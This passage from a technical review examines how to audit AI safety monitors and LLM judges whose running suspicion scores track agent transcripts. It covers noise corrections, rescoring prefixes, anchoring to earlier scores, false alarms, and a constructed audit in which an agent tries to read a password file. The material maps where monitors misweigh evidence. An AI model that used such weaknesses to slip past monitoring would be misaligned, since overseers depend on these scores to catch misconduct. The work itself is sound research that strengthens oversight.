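| Slope | −0.035 | −0.040 | 0.002 |
| Excess movement | 0.024 | 0.025 | −0.001 |

In 300 simulated runs, the uncorrected measures wrongly showed overreaction, while both corrected measures were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The corrections also worked in a version of the simulation designed to put more beliefs near 0 and 1, where the noise model is least accurate.

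The language models still overreacted after the corrections. Excess movement was positive and the slope was negative in every round and with all three prompts. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones. Beliefs estimated from the models' choices led to the same conclusion.

GPT-5-mini's estimates were also overconfident, and Akke and colleagues could not determine whether the exaggeration came from GPT-5-mini or from the models whose reasoning it read. Neither correction removes a consistent exaggeration. The models' choices gave a matching result, which makes it less likely that GPT-5-mini caused the whole effect. But the two measures are not fully independent, because the reasoning GPT-5-mini read often mentioned those choices.

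### Where these corrections fail

Both corrections require errors to be independent from one step to the next. But a monitor that misreads an ambiguous command may misread it again whenever it rereads the prefix. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, about 30% of each bias remains and still looks like overreaction.

The correction from successive changes can also hide real faults, because a monitor that overreacts and then corrects itself produces the same reversals as noise. In an extreme case, the monitor that scores only the latest chunk has no readout noise, but its excess movement is 0.025 per step from the second chunk onwards. The average product of its successive changes is −0.0126, so the correction subtracts 0.025, which removes all of the excess.

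The previous-score correction fails here too. Once the monitor has read a few chunks, its latest score is as closely related to its score two steps ago as to its score one step ago. The previous score therefore doesn't predict the next change, and the corrected slope is zero instead of −0.83. An auditor who has only a single series of scores can't distinguish this forgetful monitor from one with a steady belief and a noisy readout.

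Removing genuine reversals would make Akke and colleagues' estimate of overreaction too low, so this problem does not undermine their main finding. It is more serious for an auditor who wants to show that a monitor is sound, because a corrected result near zero could mean that the correction removed evidence of a fault.

### Scoring each prefix twice

Akke and colleagues could not repeat a moment in a model's reasoning, but an auditor can give a monitor the same prefix again. The auditor uses one reading as the instrument and the other to measure the change. If a_t and b_t are two separate readings of the same prefix, the corrected excess movement is the average of

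(2a_t − 1) × (b_t − b_{t+1}).

For example, suppose the correct score is 0.30 both before and after an irrelevant chunk, and each reading is equally likely to be 0.04 too high or too low. When the first reading is 0.34, the reading after the chunk averages 0.30, so the score appears to fall predictably. But a second reading of the text before the chunk also averages 0.30, so the average change from that second reading is zero.

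The same approach corrects the regression:

slope = Cov(a_t, b_{t+1} − b_t) / Cov(a_t, b_t).

This is a standard way to handle measurement error. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) explains that the instrument must be related to the true value but unrelated to the measurement error. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) applies the idea to the share of toxic posts people saw online, using half of the posts as an instrument for the other half. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) uses people's answers to related questions as instruments for each other. The corrected estimates were consistently larger, as expected if noise had been hiding part of the relationship.

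Taking two readings of each prefix also helps distinguish noise from forgetting. If a monitor scores only the latest chunk, a warning sign raises both readings of that prefix, and both fall when the next chunk contains no sign, so the corrected slope stays at −0.83. Errors within one series can be correlated over time without biasing the result, as long as they are unrelated to the errors in the other series.

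The live monitor already provides one series of scores, so the auditor can rescore a random tenth of the prefixes afterwards and test only the score changes that begin at those prefixes. This adds about 10% to the number of readings if the sampled prefixes have the same average length as the rest.

The extra readings also measure the noise. The average of (a_t − b_t)² equals 2σ², the amount noise adds to excess movement at each step. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) also scored prompts twice but used the average absolute gap, which requires an assumption about the shape of the error distribution. When prompts asked for an immediate answer, about half of its pairs were identical because the models used so few different numbers. The squared gap requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, but rare jumps can dominate it. If 1% of prefixes switch between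 0 and 1 and the rest never change, the average squared gap is 0.01, the same as for noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 at every prefix. The auditor needs a sample large enough to include such jumps.

The two readings must have independent errors, which *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment* (2015) notes is a key assumption whenever a repeated measurement serves as an instrument. The second reading must therefore come from a fresh session in which the monitor cannot see its first answer, and the system must not return a stored response. Errors also no longer average zero near the ends of the scale. If the correct score is 0.01, a reading can be 0.10 too high but not 0.10 too low, so both readings may be too high on average.

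At temperature 0, both readings may be identical even if adding a trivial detail to the transcript makes the score jump. The auditor can reveal this instability by using two differently worded prompts with the same meaning. It doesn't matter if one wording always gives scores 0.05 higher, because this constant difference only multiplies a change that averages zero for a coherent monitor.

Simpler remedies remove only part of the bias. Averaging five independent readings divides it by five. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), safety scores became much more stable as the number of runs rose from one to five, with smaller gains after that. Another option is to test fewer of the scores. Augenblick and Rabin kept only the first Betfair trade in each minute to reduce trading noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.02, testing only every tenth reading out of sixty would lower the expected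 ratio from 1.53 to 1.05, but it could miss a score that jumps and falls back between the selected readings.

None of these methods corrects an error that every reading shares. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that each judge scored student essays consistently but made its own kind of error. Repeating the scoring made the estimates more precise but did not remove these errors.

### When noise is itself a fault

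Removing noise is right for studying how a monitor weighs evidence, but an alarm acts on the score the monitor reports, noise included. If noise raises that score enough to trigger the alarm, the agent stops just as it would after a real warning sign. Augenblick and Rabin similarly note that large random swings in people's stated beliefs may be real changes in belief rather than reporting errors.

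Suppose a transcript's correct score stays at 0.40 for sixty chunks and the alarm is set at 0.50. If the readings have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, each has only a 0.6% chance of setting off the alarm, but the chance of at least one alarm over sixty readings is 31%. Ville's inequality does not bound the chance of these alarms, because the errors make the reported score incoherent.

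Averaging does not always remove the noise. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a small language model forecast events by taking the median of five answers. Rerunning the whole process changed its probabilities by 0.06 on average and flipped 12% of its forecasts.

Developers can have the monitor reread a prefix before an alarm stops the agent. If both readings must exceed 0.50, the chance of a false alarm in the sixty-chunk example falls from 31% to about 0.2%. However, the monitor also misses more real alarms. When the correct score is 0.52, one reading exceeds the threshold 69% of the time, but two readings both exceed it only 48% of the time. If developers instead required the average of the two readings to exceed 0.50, the monitor would catch 76% of these cases and keep the chance of a false alarm at about 1% over the sixty chunks.

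An auditor should therefore test the scores exactly as the alarm uses them, including any averaging or rereading, and then repeat the test with the noise removed. If only the first test finds a fault, the developers should make the readings more stable. If both tests find a fault, the monitor is also weighing the evidence incorrectly.

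## What tests on language models have found

The first martingale tests of language models examined learning from examples rather than monitoring. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from data in its prompt without further training. In one experiment, they showed each model a series of coin tosses and let it generate more.

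Suppose 35 of 50 coin tosses landed heads. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 36/52, or 0.692. They would give the same chance for the 75th or 150th toss, because imagining the tosses in between gives them no new information. If a language model predicts this way, the share of heads across many series it generates should be the same at every position. Falck and colleagues tested this, and also whether a generated toss predicted the change between later ones.

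Most models passed when they generated 25 coin tosses after seeing 50, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Models failed more often when they generated 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

The test is strict in that the model generates the evidence itself. Molavi showed that false expectations about the evidence can account for almost any pattern of beliefs, but that explanation does not apply here. Long series make the test harder to pass, since a 1% chance of error at each toss becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 tosses. The models tested are also several generations old, and none of them had to interpret text written by another system, as a monitor does.

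Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same question repeatedly, with each answer left in view. Before each new answer, they calculated the exact probability the model gave each option. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so these probabilities should stay the same on average. In an example with Llama, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

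Showing the model five answers that it had produced separately beforehand reduced the drift, as did extra training that pushed its early predictions towards its later ones. But calibration did not always improve. On one set of common-sense questions, the five answers raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 78% but also raised its calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. A monitor that can see its own earlier scores might drift in the same way over its first few chunks, whatever the transcript contains.

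### How much weight old evidence keeps

Two monitors can report the same score but react differently to the next chunk, because one treats its score as based on more evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this in nine open-weight models (downloadable by anyone) with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as a count of heads and tails. Then they added 16 new tosses and asked for an estimate.

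By varying the share of heads in the old and new tosses, they measured how closely the estimate followed each. If a is the effect of the old share, S is the effect of the new share and m is the number of new tosses, the weight of the old evidence is

w = m × a/S.

A perfect updater gives 64 tosses a weight of 64. The table shows the lowest and highest weights (w) across the nine models and the resulting influence of the 16 new tosses, which is 16/(w + 16).

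| Form of the 64 old tosses | Weight | Influence of the 16 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight, either form | 64 | 20% |
| Written out, lowest | 20 | 44% |
| Written out, highest | 53 | 23% |
| Summarised, lowest | 9 | 64% |
| Summarised, highest | 151 | 10% |

Every model gave a written-out record too little weight, so new tosses counted too much. Because w is a ratio, it cannot show whether a model overreacts to new evidence (β above 1) or neglects its earlier beliefs (α below 1).

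Models gave summarised tosses too much weight in some cases and too little in others. Qwen3.8-27B weighted 64 summarised tosses as if there were 151, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B weighted them as if there were 9, or 25 when the question was worded differently. This is a problem for monitors that carry a summary forward. Li and colleagues point out that a constant correction can't fix an error whose direction varies.

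The format of the new tosses also affected the results. When the 16 new tosses continued on the same line as the old record, they had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss. In several models, new tosses stated as a count moved the estimate about twice as far as the same tosses written out.

Reasoning removed most of the error. Three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, which gave the old tosses a weight of 58 to 67 whether they were summarized or written out. When these models miscounted, their answers followed the wrong count. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the written-out record. A monitor can't use this method directly, because no simple count captures everything relevant in an agent's transcript.

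### How reasoning changes a stated probability

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether the probability a model states reflects a stable belief. They asked models 16 questions about each case, including some that asked directly for a probability and some that asked for a bet or a decision. The cases concerned kidney disease, social science experiments and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the available answers. This supports using a stated score as a measure of what a capable monitor believes, although monitors often reason before they give a score, and that reasoning can change it.

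They then took 30 cases from each area and had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about each case five times. After each line of reasoning, they asked the model for a probability five times. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

This variation can be coherent, even if different lines of reasoning lead to very different probabilities, as long as their average equals the probability the model would have given beforehand. Smolin and Wilder did not ask for that earlier probability, so their experiment does not measure drift.

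This result affects the method of scoring each prefix twice to remove noise. If both scores follow from the same written reasoning, they share about half of their random variation and the correction removes only about half of the bias, so the monitor has to reason afresh for each score.

### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues tested for drift during reasoning. A model worked through a question step by step, and a second model, GPT-4o, judged how likely the answer "yes" was after each step. They then fitted the regression

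change in belief = c + M × present belief + error.

The slope M, which averages zero for a coherent belief, is the Martingale Score. He and colleagues interpret a positive slope as belief entrenchment.

The questions covered forecasts of real events, opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a research paper. He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each with no special prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of question area, model and prompt. The table gives the average slope across the six models.

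| Questions | No special prompt | Think critically | Argue only for existing belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Opinions | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

These slopes apply to a single step. At a slope of 0.031, the gap between a belief of 0.80 and one of 0.20 grows by about 0.019 in one step. If the slope stayed the same for ten steps, the gap would grow by 36%.

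The last column is a useful check because its prompt forbids counterarguments, which should increase entrenchment. The prompt doubled the slope for forecasts but hardly changed it for opinions. For paper decisions, the average slope fell to about zero, and this combination of task and prompt produced all three negative slopes. This may be because the model took such a strong position in its first step that its belief had little room to become more extreme. If so, a belief that was entrenched from the start could still get a low Martingale Score.

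He et al. also had copies of a model debate each other. The slope was positive in 41 of 54 debate settings. In debates about forecasts, 12 of 18 slopes were negative, although none was clearly different from zero. Debate adds opposing arguments to the text, so later steps are less likely to continue in the direction of earlier ones.

### Entrenchment and accuracy

He et al. then compared the size of the slope with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Settings with larger slopes tended to have worse Brier scores. For forecasts with step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score above 0.25.

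The models were therefore hardly better than someone who always answers 0.5. When a forecaster has so little skill, greater confidence alone worsens its Brier score. Answering 0.3 or 0.7 at random gives an average score of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. One would expect the association if reasoning made the models more confident without giving them better information.

The association between entrenchment and errors does not prove that entrenchment caused the errors, because He et al. controlled for the model, the prompt and the type of question but did not change entrenchment while holding everything else fixed. They also acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the association for paper acceptance decisions, possibly because those decisions are unreliable.

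A positive slope can also come from underreaction, and the Brier scores do not rule this out, since underreaction also makes forecasts less accurate.

The study also found that beliefs tended to move slightly closer to the truth, but it measured this by the absolute distance between belief and outcome, which can reward false confidence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to events that happen 70% of the time, then raises every estimate to 0.80. Its average distance from the outcome improves from 0.42 to 0.38, although its Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22.

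### Drift that may come from the judge

This study measured the beliefs of the judge that read the reasoning, so some of the drift may come from the judge. He et al. gave the judge all the steps in one list and asked it to give a probability after each, using only that step and the earlier ones. Nothing prevented it from using later steps.

Looking ahead would produce a positive slope even if the correct beliefs were coherent. Suppose the judge's score already includes a fraction k of the next change. The part that has leaked into the present score and the part still to come then point in the same direction, and the slope is

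k(1 − k) × variance of the changes / variance of the scores.

If k is 0.2 and the changes have a quarter of the variance of the scores, the slope is 0.04, close to the average of 0.037 for forecasts. To rule this out, He and colleagues could have the judge score each prefix with the later steps removed.

They consider judge bias highly unlikely because scores from three other language models and two human evaluators correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. But such correlations mostly reflect whether judges agree on which answers are likely. They can be high even if every judge drifts in the same way, and the human evaluators followed the same instructions as the models.

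Random noise cannot explain the positive slopes. Independent errors in the judge's scores push the slope down, as explained earlier, so removing them would raise the estimate. If noise made up 4% of the variance in the scores, the average slope for forecasts would be about 0.08 instead of 0.037. The correction needed is probably smaller, because the judge wrote all the scores for a chain of reasoning in one reply, so its errors may have been similar from step to step.

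### Why other studies found overreaction

Most of the other evidence suggests the opposite, that models overreact to new information. Kawada and Kellis found that models gave too little weight to their earlier odds. Akke and colleagues found overreaction even after correcting for noise, and Li and colleagues found that models gave new coin tosses too much weight relative to a written-out record. The new evidence in all three studies came from outside the model, whereas in the Martingale Score study the model wrote the next step itself.

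That difference could explain the conflict. A model that leans towards "yes" is likely to write another argument for "yes", so a coherent reader would expect one and discount it. Suppose that after one argument for "yes", the next step also favours "yes" 90% of the time, whether or not "yes" is correct. The second argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the judge's belief. A judge that treats it as independent evidence with a ratio of 1.2 will raise its belief in "yes" from 0.60 to 0.64. The same mistake lowers that belief when the model leans towards "no", so the slope is positive.

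On this explanation, a model can stick to its own line of argument and still overreact to outside evidence. He and colleagues tested only for the first error and left outside evidence to later work. A monitor could make both errors, because it reads another system's text and often writes its own reasoning before giving a score. These studies do not show which error would be larger.

### Judges that can see an earlier score

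A monitor that carries its old score forward may anchor to it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for anchoring in eight models that rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. A score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

Each judge rated every text under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In the second, the prompt also described the text as a revision. In the third, the prompt added an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random between 0 and 3.99. They attempted 192,000 evaluations and obtained 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the third condition with the first.

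| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models lowered their scores towards the irrelevant earlier ones. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose small change could be due to chance. The two largest drops were in commercial models, so anchoring is not limited to small models.

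The experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier score. The prompt also included an attempt number, and every earlier score was below the acceptance threshold, so a judge may have marked the text down simply because someone seemed to have rejected it before. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test high earlier scores, which would show whether judges also raise their scores.

Smaller experiments with GPT-4.1 had mixed results. On one piece of creative writing, the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt also included the attempt number and an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.27. In the model described earlier, of a monitor that stays too close to its old score, this corresponds to a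 λ of about 0.27.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies on that summary. Asking the judge to reason through each criterion increased the total drop from 0.43 to 0.63. A warning to disregard earlier scores removed the effect of the number's size, but the total drop was still 0.46. A monitor with this fault might give scores that are too low throughout, even if it shows no link between one change and the next.

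The effect also appeared in real data from a system that checks whether marketing messages follow the rules. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of the errors without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. When Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a false label for messages the classifier had labelled correctly, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Here the warning worked, and GPT-4.1 was equally accurate with and without the label.

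It can be rational for a judge to use an earlier score, since a genuine score can contain useful information and nobody told these judges that the numbers were random. But an earlier score adds little for a monitor that rereads the whole prefix, because the monitor already has the evidence behind that score.

### Accuracy at different prefix lengths

Studies of safety classifiers more often measure how early a classifier can recognise harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 responses from seven open-weight models; 3.7% of the responses were harmful. They trained five classifiers on complete responses, then tested them on the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of each test response.

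Accuracy here means the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags. On the test set, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.036. After 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their final accuracy. The best of them, a version of Llama Guard, scored about 0.05 on the prompt alone, 0.78 after 30% of the response and 0.885 at the end.

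These curves don't test coherence, because they depend only on how a classifier ranks responses at each length. In the earlier example of misconduct with a starting suspicion of 0.10, an overreacting monitor (β = 2) and an underreacting one (β = 0.5) rank every transcript as a perfect updater does, so all three would have the same accuracy curves. Yet only the perfect updater's average score stays at 0.10. A monitor could also add 0.01 to every score at each chunk without changing its curve, as long as no score reached 1.

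A falling accuracy curve would be more informative than a rising one. If a monitor's score is the correct probability given everything it has read so far, its expected Brier score cannot get worse as it reads more of the same transcript. A monitor whose accuracy falls is therefore losing or misusing evidence, but one whose accuracy rises could still be making any of the updating errors in the example above.

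Llama Guard's results do suggest that its scores are not coherent probabilities. Mishra and colleagues chose each classifier's threshold using complete responses and kept it fixed. Llama Guard flagged almost every prompt-response pair before it received any of the response, but only about 4% at the end. For a calibrated score, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that F1, or about 0.40 here. Coherent scores would average 0.036 before the response, so at most 9% of them could be above 0.40.

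This is unsurprising, because the developers did not train the classifier to give calibrated probabilities. They trained it only on complete responses and gave extra weight to harmful examples, which inflates scores. A classifier with excellent final accuracy can therefore produce early scores that are not reliable as probabilities.

Other accuracy tests use a different event. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a model's internal activity to score every token as the model writes. Its main benchmark has 210 manually checked examples, including responses that begin safely and turn harmful later. Every token before the harmful part counts as safe, so the benchmark penalizes a monitor that correctly predicts the harm and raises its score early.

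This benchmark rewards a good estimate of harm so far, which should drift upwards on average, rather than harm by the end, which should not. Across three benchmarks, a randomly chosen harmful token received a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the best external streaming classifier. Ant Group scores a whole response by its highest token score, and a running maximum also drifts upwards. Both choices are reasonable for a system meant to stop harmful text as it appears, but a martingale test of either score would wrongly report a fault.

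### Running suspicion scores remain untested

A brief search in December 2026 found no study that applies a martingale, excess-movement or mean-reversion test to an AI monitor's running suspicion score. The closest evidence comes from the tests described above, which used coin tosses, forecasts, scientific experiments and text ratings. None of those tasks involves watching another system for misconduct.

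The monitor prompt in *PreAct-Bench* already includes some of what a test of coherent updating needs. It describes the suspicion score as the probability that the sequence of steps contains something unethical. It also calls for precise numbers instead of multiples of 5 or 10, which should reduce rounding errors if monitors comply.

Mishra and colleagues have released their data, code and classifiers, and their test set contains 6,998 responses with final labels. Researchers could use these to test coherence, but they would need to rescore the responses after fixed numbers of tokens, because a cut at 30% of a response depends on its final length, which is unknown until the response ends.

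## Auditing an LLM judge or safety classifier step by step

Auditing a running suspicion score requires recorded transcripts, their true labels and a way to rerun the monitor on any prefix, but not access to the monitor's internal workings. The order of the steps matters because several of the errors described earlier come from choices made after seeing the scores.

1. Define the event in one sentence and put it in the monitor's prompt, for example "the agent breaks its instructions at some point in the whole transcript, if nobody intervenes". State the base rate there too.
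2. Choose the chunks by a rule that depends only on the prefix, such as a cut after every command and its result, or after every 2,000 tokens.
3. Write down the tests, the instruments and any reversion point.
4. Score every prefix at least twice, in fresh sessions, and keep scoring after the score crosses the alarm threshold.
5. Add the true label to each transcript as a final score of 0 or 1.
6. Weight the transcripts so that the share of bad ones matches the monitor's starting score.
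7. Run the chosen tests, keeping the changes between chunks separate from the final change to the label.
8. Calculate standard errors from differences between transcripts, not between individual scores.

The people who label the transcripts should not see the monitor's scores, because the scores may influence their labels and so hide the monitor's errors. If a language model does the labelling, it should not be the model the monitor uses, since both would misunderstand the same things.

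For step 8, the auditor can use a bootstrap. This means drawing whole transcripts at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculating the result. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results gives the standard error. Akke and colleagues resampled whole series of experiments. Kapetanovic and colleagues resampled their 20 texts, not the individual scores, because scoring the same text again gives no information about other texts. If several transcripts come from one task, the auditor should draw them as a group.

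### How many transcripts

The batch should be large enough for total movement to be at least 3. For resolved transcripts, the auditor can use Augenblick and Rabin's work to check this before scoring anything, by adding up π_0(1−π_0) over the batch. The last column of the table uses a total of 25, which is the expected movement in their simulated samples of 100 streams. In those samples, the test detected mild overreaction or underreaction a little over 60% of the time.

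| Starting score | Transcripts for a total of 3 | Transcripts for a total of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 34 | 278 |
| 0.01 | about 303 | about 2,525 |

The simulations did not cover low starting scores, so the last column is only a rough guide for them. The middle column gives the minimum number of transcripts needed for the test's error rate to be reliable, but a sample that small is unlikely to reveal a mild fault. At a base rate of 0.10, a random batch of 34 transcripts contains three or four bad ones on average and has a 3% chance of containing none.

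Fixing the number of bad transcripts in advance makes the audit much more precise. In the earlier example that starts at 0.10, with one chunk followed by the label, about 85% of the variance in a coherent monitor's excess movement comes from chance variation in the number of bad transcripts. The standard error of the average excess is 0.012 for a random batch of 250 transcripts, but 0.005 if the auditor picks exactly 25 bad and 225 good ones.

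Reading takes most of the compute. The monitor rereads the whole prefix each time it gives a score, so scoring 278 sixty-chunk transcripts twice takes about a million chunk-readings. Rescoring only a random tenth of the prefixes reduces this to about 560,000.

### When the scores are not probabilities

Some classifiers output a score that only ranks transcripts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this problem in reward models, which score the quality of answers. It also describes two standard ways to convert such scores into probabilities using labelled data. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. According to the guide, one conversion may not suit every kind of prompt, because the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative writing task.

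The same score can also correspond to different probabilities at different prefix lengths, so converting scores to probabilities can create drift. Suppose a classifier outputs the number of warning signs so far. The table shows the correct probability for each count.

| Signs so far | Before reading | After one chunk | After two chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| 1 | | 0.308 | 0.100 |
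| 2 | | | 0.640 |

Developers who fit the conversion on complete two-chunk transcripts will use the last column at every length. The average converted score is then 0.007 before reading, 0.031 after one chunk and 0.10 after two. This upward drift occurs even though the count contains all the evidence and the last column is correct for complete transcripts. Fitting a separate conversion for each length removes it.

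Separate conversions can also hide drift. They force the average score at every length to equal the share of bad transcripts in the data used to fit them, so a test of the average change on the same data will always pass. The auditor should fit the conversions on one batch and test them on another. If users see the raw scores as probabilities, the auditor should test those too.

A conversion may not need much data. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 labels reduced a judge's calibration error on steps of mathematical reasoning from 0.073 to 0.011. The same conversion also worked on other subjects but not on code, which is a serious limitation for monitors of coding agents.

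### A constructed audit of two judges

The following judges and scores are invented. An auditor has 250 transcripts, of which 25 are bad. In 65 transcripts, the first chunk contains an attempt to read a password file, and 20 of those transcripts are bad. Five of the other 185 are bad. The second chunk is a log of the commands in the first, so it adds no information.

Both judges start at the stated base rate of 0.10. Judge A rereads the whole prefix each time and treats the log as a repeat. Judge B receives only its last score and the new chunk, so it treats the log as new evidence. Each of Judge A's scores is equally likely to be too high or too low, by 0.10 if the attempt has appeared and by 0.02 otherwise. Judge B always gives the same score for the same input.

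The auditor has chosen in advance to test the second change, where a judge that carries its score forward might count one event twice. The table gives the expected results. Z is the result divided by its standard error, and the auditor again rejects coherence if Z is beyond ±1.96.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before and after the log, attempt made | 0.308 → 0.308 | 0.308 → 0.640 |
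| Average score before and after the log, no attempt | 0.027 → 0.027 | 0.027 → 0.007 |
| Average change | 0 | +0.072 (Z = 7.3) |
| Excess movement, one reading per prefix | 0.006 (Z = 2.4) | 0.019 (Z = 4.7) |
| Excess movement, corrected with a second reading | 0 | 0.019 (Z = 4.7) |

With only one reading per prefix, the auditor would reject both judges. Noise alone adds 0.02 to Judge A's excess movement in transcripts with an attempt and 0.0008 in the rest, an average of 0.006 across all transcripts. The second reading removes this bias, so Judge A passes, but Judge B still fails. An auditor who checked only whether a judge gives the same answer each time it reads a prefix would have preferred Judge B.

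Adding the labels confirms the verdict on Judge B. Its average score falls by 0.072, because only 20 of the 65 transcripts it scores at 0.64 are bad. Over all three changes, its movement averages 0.148, which is 1.64 times the 0.09 expected of a coherent judge. Z again depends on how the auditor calculates the standard error. It is 4.7 if the 750 changes are treated as independent and 3.7 if the error is calculated by transcript. With an alarm threshold of 0.50, Judge B flags 65 transcripts, 45 of them falsely. By Ville's inequality, a coherent judge would flag at most 50 on average.

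Judge B weighs new evidence correctly but doesn't keep track of what it has already counted, so telling it to react less would be the wrong repair. Its score of 0.64 would have been right if the second chunk had contained a new, independent attempt. Because a score that rises too far and then falls back also looks like overreaction, the auditor can identify the actual error only by changing the judge's input.

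### Finding the cause

Each check in the table changes one feature of the input and compares the scores with those from the original version.

| Change | Coherent monitor | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Add neutral turns | The score stays the same | Movement towards 0.5: base-rate neglect. Towards the usual score: forgetting. Away from 0.5: entrenchment. Upwards from every level: drift with length |
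| Use larger or smaller chunks | Scores agree wherever the cuts coincide | Evidence lost between chunks, or a weight that depends on how much arrives at once |
| Swap two independent pieces of evidence | The final score is the same | Too much or too little weight on the earlier belief |
| Hide the earlier score from a monitor that rereads everything | The score stays the same on average | Anchoring |
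| Resample what happens next | The next scores average to the present one | A fault at that prefix, with an important exception explained below |

Neutral turns can also be used to measure the exponent α, the weight a monitor gives to its earlier belief. α equals the log-odds after the neutral turn divided by the log-odds before it. If a timestamp moves the score from 0.10 to 0.15, α is about 0.79, and the same α would move a score of 0.90 to 0.85. Testing both low and high scores distinguishes base-rate neglect, which moves both toward 0.5, from an upward drift, which would raise both. The added text should be something like a timestamp, which gives the agent no chance to misbehave. An extra step by the agent can change the number of opportunities for misconduct, so even a coherent monitor's score might move.

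Larger chunks give the auditor fewer scores, which is not a problem in itself. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone whose beliefs are observed only occasionally looks like someone who received several signals at once, and both can be coherent. But wherever two chunkings end a chunk at the same point in the transcript, the monitor's scores should match, because it has read the same text. Suppose a monitor weighs evidence by the formula that described people in the card experiment. Its score rises from 0.10 to 0.51 if it reads two warning signs in separate chunks, but only to 0.43 if it reads them in one. The correct score is 0.64 in both cases.

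To test for anchoring, the auditor should remove the earlier score in some runs and replace it with random high or low values in others. Kapetanovic and colleagues add that the auditor also needs to try an unrelated number in the same position, to tell whether the effect comes from the score itself or just from the presence of extra fields. The auditor should test more than one type of transcript, because the judges in their study lowered scores by 0.34 on average for factual answers but only 0.05 for code reviews.

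Removing one part of an agent's setup can force the auditor to change another. Akke and colleagues removed the record of past results from an agent's prompt to test whether the record kept the agent close to options it had already tried. This meant they also had to switch off a filter in the agent's tool, because the agent could no longer see what had been filtered out earlier, so they tested all four combinations of the two changes.

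### Resampling from one prefix

The last check comes closest to the definition of coherence. The auditor stops at a prefix, lets the agent continue from there many times in a sandbox, and has the monitor score each continuation after one more chunk. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) uses similar continuations to train a safety classifier called StreamGuard. The paper defines the correct score for a prefix as the average harmfulness of its likely completions, and estimates it from 16 continuations, four from each of four language models.

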